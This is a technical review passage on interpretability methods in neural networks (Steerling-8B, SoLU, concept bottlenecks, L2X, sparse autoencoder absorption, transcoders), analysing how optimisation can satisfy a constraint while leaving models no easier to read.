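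The tests that change the model's behaviour are more informative. Mack and colleagues edited one, two or four entries to change a prediction, such as whether "he" or "she" follows the name of an occupation. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on all three tasks, though one task had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run. They also tried to steer the model's writing towards a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, the best scores were very low, about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense model.

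The large model in these tests was trained with additional objectives intended to make its features more distinctive. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.808 for the model used to estimate the eightfold compute penalty, so its own penalty is somewhat higher than eightfold.

### Steerling-8B leaves the channel open

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, seems to offer the best trade-off between interpretability and capability. Madsen and colleagues report that making it interpretable added only a "small, fixed" offset to how its performance scales with compute. Whether this is evidence about information constraints depends on what the model's design restricts.

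Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. Just before its output layer, a concept module divides the model's internal state h into three parts. The known part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts. The unknown part, u, does the same for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder is whatever these two parts miss:

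ε = h − k − u.

The module then adds the three parts together and passes the sum to the output layer:

k + u + ε = k + u + (h − k − u) = h.

The output layer therefore receives exactly the same state as it would without the module. When the finished model runs, the module removes no information, even if the labelled concepts describe the state poorly.

Training puts some pressure on the model to use its concepts by randomly dropping parts of the remainder, at a rate of 30% in the scaling experiments, and by rewarding the unknown part for reconstructing what the known part leaves out. Neither method caps the information the model can use, so Steerling-8B's small capability penalty is weak evidence about the penalty an information constraint would impose.

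Guide Labs tested a version without the remainder, in which every prediction has to go through the known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the gap in capability was large enough for them to keep the remainder. This supports the view that a real restriction reduces capability, even though the unknown concepts still provided a large unlabelled channel.

Because the design's output layer is linear, the score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the remainder. This lets a person see how much of a prediction comes from labelled concepts without relying on a separate explanation. But the sum does not show how the earlier layers computed which concepts were present.

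### How small and how fixed the offset is

To measure the effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget. They then fitted a power law, with loss proportional to compute raised to an exponent. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows.

For ordinary models that predict one token at a time, the exponent relating loss to compute was −0.060 without the concept module and −0.070 with it. For models of Steerling-8B's type, it was −0.053 without and −0.072 with. This difference in exponents is the offset described as small and fixed, but it does not produce a fixed gap in loss. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 24% with an exponent of −0.060 and by 28% with −0.070. Taken literally, these exponents imply that the interpretable models would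 eventually overtake the others.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is because the concept module is the same size in every model. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest interpretable models do unusually badly for their compute. This explanation is sensible, but it also means that the exponents are a poor measure of the lasting cost. The module's falling share of parameters is better evidence that one part of the cost, the module itself, becomes negligible in large models.

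The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the claim suggests. Madsen and colleagues trained models without the module on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and models with it on 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. These ranges overlap by a factor of only ten, although they describe their experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and the experiments include no matching model without the module at that scale. The curve fitted to the interpretable models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly accurately (2.61, compared with an actual loss of 2.72), but this does not measure how far the model falls short of an unconstrained one.

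Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But those models also differ from it in their data and in how they generate text. Steerling-8B's training data also contained little mathematics or code, and for a large part of the run, training masked so much of the text that scores on two benchmarks fell. The 10% gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the loss in capability caused by the concept module.

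### Metrics that the developer chose

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. They measure it with four metrics they chose, three of which track properties that training directly rewards, including how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts and how little its known and unknown parts overlap. Improvement on these three shows that larger models get better at their training objectives, but not that people understand them better.

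The third metric, concept contribution, is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 out of 1, but this doesn't show that people could read most of each prediction, because the metric counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. If the labelled concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, the unlabelled ones 10 and the remainder 1, the metric would be 11/12, or 0.92, although only a twelfth of the total came from labelled concepts.

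The fourth metric is a better test because training does not reward it directly. A language model rates how well each labelled concept's name matches the words that the concept promotes. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues also showed people lists of words associated with a concept and asked them to rate possible names for it. The automatically generated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These ratings are good evidence that the labels make sense, but they do not test whether people can predict what the model will do.

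Interpretability also did not rise steadily during Steerling-8B's training. The match between concepts and their names peaked in the first third of the run, and the overlap between the known and unknown parts increased sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues blame the training schedule for the overlap. Near the end of the run, they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state, but about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. They later added a training phase for steering, but the earlier failure shows that a clearly labeled concept does not always give people a reliable way to control the model.

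### Cost and scale together

| Model | Limit | Gain in legibility | Cost | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook features | A few discrete codes per layer, such as 8 out of 10,000 | Interpretable features that can steer the model | No compute ratio; similar layers with learned dictionaries take 3 to 16 times as long per token | 410 million parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | About 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 | Circuits 16 times smaller; reliable descriptions for 10 to 15% of sampled nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
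| ParityTransformer | 48 dictionary entries per MLP in the two-level version | Fewer edits to change predictions; better probing but worse explanations | About 14 times the compute at 200 million parameters and 8 times at 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Steerling-8B | No limit on total information | An exact breakdown of predictions into labelled and unlabelled parts | Small changes in scaling exponents; benchmarks within about 10% of other models | 8 billion parameters |

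The largest model also has the smallest penalty, but it does not limit information at all, so it doesn't show that the penalty for interpretability shrinks with scale. Weight sparsity has the largest penalty and gives the most detailed explanations, but it has worked only in small models. A better test is whether the penalty for a single method changes as its models grow, and only the ParityTransformer has a compute ratio at more than one size. Its results are encouraging but come from two sizes at different stages of training.

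Whether the penalty grows with scale also depends on how one measures it. Suppose a constraint always multiplies the compute needed to reach a given loss by eight. On Madsen and colleagues' curve for ordinary models, having an eighth of the compute raises the loss by about 13%. The constrained model's loss would therefore be about 0.4 higher when the unconstrained model's loss is 3, but less than 0.3 higher when it is 2. This gap would shrink with scale even though the compute ratio stayed the same. But the extra cost of matching an unconstrained model would rise from $7 million for a $1 million training run to $700 million for a $100 million one.

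A convincing test would train constrained and unconstrained models at four or more sizes, with the same number of tokens per parameter and complete learning-rate schedules. It would also have to measure legibility the same way at every size, because Gao and colleagues found that longer training improved their models' predictions but made the circuits harder to read. A constraint could keep the same compute ratio at every scale and still provide less legibility for that compute as models grow.

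## How a constraint can be met without making the model legible

Extra compute is worth spending on a constrained model only if people can then read the model. Nobody knows how to write legibility into a training objective, so developers train for something that often accompanies it, such as having few active units. A model can do well on this substitute and remain as hard to read as before. This can happen without any intent to game the measure, because optimising an imperfect measure normally has this result.

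Suppose training minimises prediction loss plus a penalty, and two versions of a model have the same penalty, but a person can read only the first. If the second has a prediction loss even 0.01 nats lower, training favours it, because the objective doesn't measure whether anyone can read the model. A model can meet the constraint and still be unreadable in several ways, each of which needs a different fix. The useful information may end up in a channel that the penalty doesn't measure, in the exact value of a labelled score, or in the choice of what to show. The explanation may also describe a different computation from the one the model performs.

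### Weak signals that a later step amplifies

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to give each internal feature its own neuron by changing the function that a language model's neurons apply. The new function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. A single strong neuron therefore keeps almost all its activity, while activity spread across many neurons shrinks. This discourages superposition, although it sets no limit on bits.

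Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and this capability penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a list of activations to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this step, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

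SoLU neurons also seemed easier to interpret. Evaluators spent a minute or two on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a gap that could easily be due to chance because the sample had only 60 neurons from each version.

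However, normalisation can restore what SoLU suppresses. The table follows two patterns of activity through a layer with four neurons.

| Pattern | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Spread across all four | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

After SoLU, the first pattern is six times as strong as the second, which is the spread pattern. After normalisation, the two are equally strong, and the spread pattern is exactly as it started. The evaluators looked at neurons after SoLU but before normalisation, where they would see a clear feature for the first pattern and very little for the second, although later layers receive both at full strength.

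Some evidence suggests that this happens in real models. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples unrelated to those words were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which step. Normalisation may also have helped performance in other ways, since the team originally added it to improve training.

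Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because they could understand more neurons. But they warned that anyone who looked only at SoLU's output could wrongly believe they had seen every feature. They later lost confidence in their measure, since a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Examining neurons across their full range of activity, as the team did in later work, can reveal this problem but doesn't remove the hidden features. Leaving out the normalisation would suppress those features but bring back the original capability penalty.

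### What a one-word answer leaves in the scores

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but a language model produces it by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much unneeded information those scores contain. They gave three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover other facts about the picture from the scores.

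A probe given only LLaVA-7B's scores for "yes" and "no" identified the object's material 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the scores for roughly the 70 highest-scoring tokens, accuracy rose to 71%, not far below the 80% that a probe reached from the model's best internal layer. When the question was about something else in a photograph of an everyday scene, a probe given a similar number of scores could still tell whether a person was present 84% of the time.

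Nobody had trained these models to discard such information. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to be ready for questions it hasn't received, and that the connections that carry activations past each layer tend to preserve information. The probes show that the information is available, but not that the answer depends on it. Still, a person who reads "yes" gets far less information than a later program that reads the scores.

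Fedzechkina and colleagues tested a restriction that some commercial services already impose, revealing only the 20 highest scores, but they did not propose a repair. With this restriction, a probe could identify the colour of LLaVA-7B's object 54% to 56% of the time at best, down from about 80% with all the scores but still well above the 12% expected from guessing. A probe trained on only 100 questions could recover some facts at above-chance rates. Withholding the scores entirely would prevent users from reading them directly, but if the service chooses its answers at random according to the model's probabilities, a user can estimate those probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly.

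### Extra information in a concept's exact value

A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "has a red breast", and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. People can read the scores and correct them if they are wrong. This works only if a score carries no information beyond its named concept. Any extra information is called leakage.

Suppose two of four equally common bird species have red breasts. A score of exactly 0 or 1 for "has a red breast" conveys 1 bit, so a classifier that receives nothing else can name the species only half the time. Now suppose training settles on these scores.

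| Species | Red breast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 |
| B | Yes | 0.92 |
| C | No | 0.08 |
| D | No | 0.02 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. The exact values convey 2 bits and identify the species every time, but the label accounts for only one of those bits.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the model mistakenly gives a bird of species B a score of 0.08, a person who sees the red breast might change the score to 1. The classifier has learned that scores near 1 mean species A, so it gives the wrong answer even though the correction is right.

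Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the second bit in this example. With many concepts, however, the network can use a pattern of wrong or irrelevant concepts as a code. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares exact and two-valued scores on photographs of birds. When the concepts and the classifier were trained together, accuracy was 70.8% with exact scores and 65.0% with two-valued ones. A measure of leakage within individual concepts barely fell, from 4.69 to 4.31.

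The paper's own fix penalises the mutual information between the image and the concepts, while rewarding accurate concepts and accurate final answers. One version estimates the mutual information directly, and the other replaces it with simpler entropy terms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with exact scores whose parts were trained together. The last column is for a model that only had to predict the answer.

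| Images | No penalty | Entropy version | Direct estimate | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 91.9 |
| Animals | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Objects | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

The penalty almost closed the gap on objects, made little difference on animals and left a gap of 19 points on birds. Some other designs did slightly worse with it on animals. It had more effect on leakage, cutting the score within individual bird concepts from 4.69 to about 2.0, though leakage across the whole set of concepts fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. The penalty also made corrections more useful. As the researchers replaced more bird concepts with their true values, accuracy averaged about 65% with the penalty and 54% without it.

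It is less clear that these gains came from limiting information. The researchers measured how much information the concepts conveyed about the image, and found that the concepts in some ordinary models conveyed less than those in the penalised ones. They suggest that the ordinary models discarded useful information while keeping some that was irrelevant. They also tried six penalty strengths and found no clear pattern. The results are good evidence that the training method reduces leakage, but only weak evidence that it does so by limiting information.

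### Masks that give away the answer

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector chooses a few parts of an input, and a predictor has to give the answer from those parts alone. The predictor's success does not show that the selector has found the evidence for the answer.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a limit on the number of inputs can fail to make a model interpretable. In a method called L2X, a selector chose one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and a predictor identified the digit from that pixel 96.0% of the time. No single pixel contains that much evidence. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. An image of 28 by 28 pixels offers 784 choices, enough to encode 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The predictor can learn, for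 example, that one position always means 7, without using the pixel's brightness.

The researchers' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate classifier on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Which pixels are visible then doesn't depend on the digit, so the classifier cannot learn a code from their positions. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, the classifier identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the same code.

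The repair, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections too, so the selector has to find pixels that are informative in themselves. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, while the best of the three rivals fell from 92.8% to 56.9%. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These results are strong, but the drop from 93.8% to 86.7% suggests that the selector may still exploit quirks of its own predictor.

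A jointly trained selector can also leave out a fact that determines which other facts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether the patient will die, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the result is normal. The selector can show the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test, because the choice between them already reveals its result. In artificial data with this structure, the competing methods selected the deciding fact 24% to 62% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it.

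Bang and colleagues' method also trains an explainer together with the network that takes its selections as input, so the two could in principle develop such a code. Counting the words or pixels shown would not reveal whether they had.

### Why sparsity rewards a feature with gaps

Sparse autoencoders are prone to feature absorption, where a general dictionary entry fails to activate because a more specific one is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

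Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two perpendicular unit vectors. Every "snake" token has both features. An ideal dictionary has one entry for each vector and activates both entries on "snake". But the "snake" entry can point halfway between the two vectors and represent both features by itself.

| Dictionary | Entries active on "snake" | L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | Reconstruction error |
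|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| "Snake" absorbs "starts with S" | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the second because it is sparser. In the second, the "starts with S" entry activates on "sun" and "salt" but not on "snake". A person who looks only at the entry's strongest examples cannot tell that it misses "snake".

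A larger dictionary has room for more specific entries, so it can create more gaps in where a general entry activates. If separate entries covered 600 of every 1,000 tokens that start with S, and each absorbed the general feature, the "starts with S" entry would activate on only the other 400.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the cause with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the entry for the first absorbed the second, more general feature. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

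The researchers found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. One dictionary entry appeared to represent "starts with S", but on the word "short" it did not activate and an entry for that word activated instead. The "short" entry's direction had about a fifth as much in common with "starts with S", but the entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the shared part of its direction, disabling the entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This is good evidence that the entry had taken over the general feature's role.

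Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It was measured as the share of words whose first letter a probe identified correctly, but for which the general entries did not activate and one other entry clearly dominated. This measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where the general entry activates too weakly or several entries share its role. Adjusting the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. Someone who used a single entry to watch for deceptive behaviour could miss the cases that had acquired their own entries.

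Dictionaries that are too narrow have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one entry mixes several features. Suppose there is room for only one entry, which is either on or off, and a quarter of the tokens that start with S are "snake". If the entry represents only "starts with S", it misses the "snake" direction a quarter of the time, and the average squared error is 0.25. Adding a quarter of the "snake" direction to the entry lowers the average error to 0.19. The entry still activates on the right tokens, but changing its value also changes how much the model represents snakes. Reconstruction error causes this mixing, so reducing the sparsity penalty wouldn't help.

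Chanin and colleagues suggested that building a hierarchy into the dictionary might reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders do this by training nested dictionaries. For instance, the first 1,000 entries, the first 4,000, and all 16,000 might each have to reconstruct the activations on their own. General features tend to go into the smallest dictionary because they are useful most often.

This penalizes absorption in the "snake" example if the smallest dictionary has an entry for "starts with S" but not for "snake". On the word "snake", that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the entry activates and 2 if it doesn't, because neither feature is then represented. Absorption still reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error. If each dictionary's error has equal weight, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7.

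The repair gives no such protection if both entries are in the smallest dictionary. That dictionary is also narrow, which causes hedging. Developers can reduce hedging by putting less weight on that dictionary's reconstruction error, but this also weakens the pressure against absorption.

### Small circuits that compute something else

Gao and colleagues find small circuits in their weight-sparse transformers by pruning, which means disabling as many nodes as possible while keeping the model able to do a given task. Pruning is another optimisation, and it favours small circuits that give the right answers, whether or not the full model computes those answers the same way.

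A replication on small models trained on simple stories exposed this weakness. The original task was to complete a sentence with "he" or "she" to match the name in it, and about ten nodes were enough. A nonsense version required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time. Nothing in training should have taught the full model this rule, so the pruning algorithm had apparently assembled it by disabling selected parts of the model.

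Even on sensible tasks, some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned one. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence in the pruned one. The pruned model still answered correctly because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. The pruned circuit would therefore give a reader a clear but wrong account of how the full model finds the name.

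Another task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. The correct pronoun matched the first name's gender, but the sentences used for pruning always contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied mainly on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 produced circuits that did well enough on the original sentences to keep. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

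Layer normalisation may again be part of the explanation. Disabling most of a model weakens its activations, and the final normalisation step scales them back up, so a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. Holding the rescaling at its value in the full model prevented this and produced much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so the remedy is unreliable. A stricter test would disable many combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, including combinations chosen to make the circuit fail.

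This problem comes from the pruning and does not show that sparse training is a mistake. Sparse models in the replication usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found. The replication also set disabled nodes to zero. The original method set them to their average values, which gives larger circuits and may give more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit also passed a harder test by correctly predicting mistakes that the full model made.

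The same difficulty affects transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one of a model's layers from its input, using a few active dictionary entries. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) tested one on a layer that calculates the absolute value of each number it receives. The layer treats each number separately, and the transcoder normally learned to do the same.

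Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the training data. This input normally needs three active entries, one for each 1, but the transcoder learned a special entry that could reproduce the whole output alone. Such entries appeared when training combined repeated data with a sparsity penalty. The original layer had no special treatment for this input, so the transcoder's explanation of the layer was unfaithful.

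The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special entry adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and copies the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1) the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the special entry returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it wrongly makes each output depend on all three inputs.

Olah proposed penalising this difference by comparing how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. This removed the special entry in the toy model, although some other entries remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might also learn to get around the new penalty by using barely active entries with large weights. Olah presented the work as preliminary and did not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition affects these responses too.

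*Cross-layer* transcoders let an entry in one layer contribute directly to the predicted outputs of all later layers. This can shorten an explanation when several layers strengthen the same feature. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the explanation can also leave out steps in the model's calculation.

The paper's test model checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no entries in the second layer. Its first-layer entries acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer kept the step that combines the comparisons.

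The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it penalizes the combined length of an entry's output weights. An entry that writes to four layers with strength 1 in each has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate entries would total 4. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active entries were distributed across layers.

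The same problem seems to occur in real language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active entries in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence. With the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to simply recall the text, but with separate transcoders it appeared to combine some recall with general knowledge about lists of verbs. Changing the verb entries also affected the model's predictions for an invented licence. This favours the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because nobody knows the model's true computation.

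### What a limit on bits would prevent

Many of these failures involve limits on quantities such as the number of active units or visible pixels, rather than on information. A bit limit would count all the information a channel carries, including what is carried by weak activations, exact values and the choice of which pixel to show.

A strict limit on information would close off hidden channels like the one that SoLU and normalisation may create together. The distributed bottleneck, for example, adds noise to each message. If a network weakens a signal and amplifies it later, it amplifies the noise too, so the signal is no easier to recover. A strict limit would also force a model to remove most of the unneeded information from its logits, but a general-purpose model might then lose facts that it needs for the next question.

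An information limit would only partly prevent concept leakage. In the example with four birds, a limit of 1 bit leaves no room to distinguish species A from species B if training also requires the concept to be correct. But a concept that applies to 10% of images needs just 0.47 bits, so the same limit would leave more than half a bit for leakage. Developers would have to set a separate limit for each concept and estimate the information accurately.

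A bit limit would not stop a mask from encoding the answer. Identifying a digit takes 3.3 bits whether the message is real evidence or a code, so a limit tight enough to block the code would also block an accurate explanation.

It would not prevent absorption either. Suppose 10% of tokens start with S, including the 1% that are "snake". With or without absorption, the entries for "starts with S" and "snake" have three possible joint states, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, so together they carry 0.52 bits. If the code describes each entry separately, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' description length, absorption even shortens the description of the "starts with S" entry from 0.47 to 0.44 bits, because the entry is active less often.

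A bit limit is least able to fix unfaithful circuits, because a wrong account of a computation may be shorter than the right one. Detecting them requires changing the model itself. For example, in the model that compares a with b and c with d, disabling the second layer's only neuron stops the model from computing the answer, even though the cross-layer transcoder's explanation gives that layer no role.
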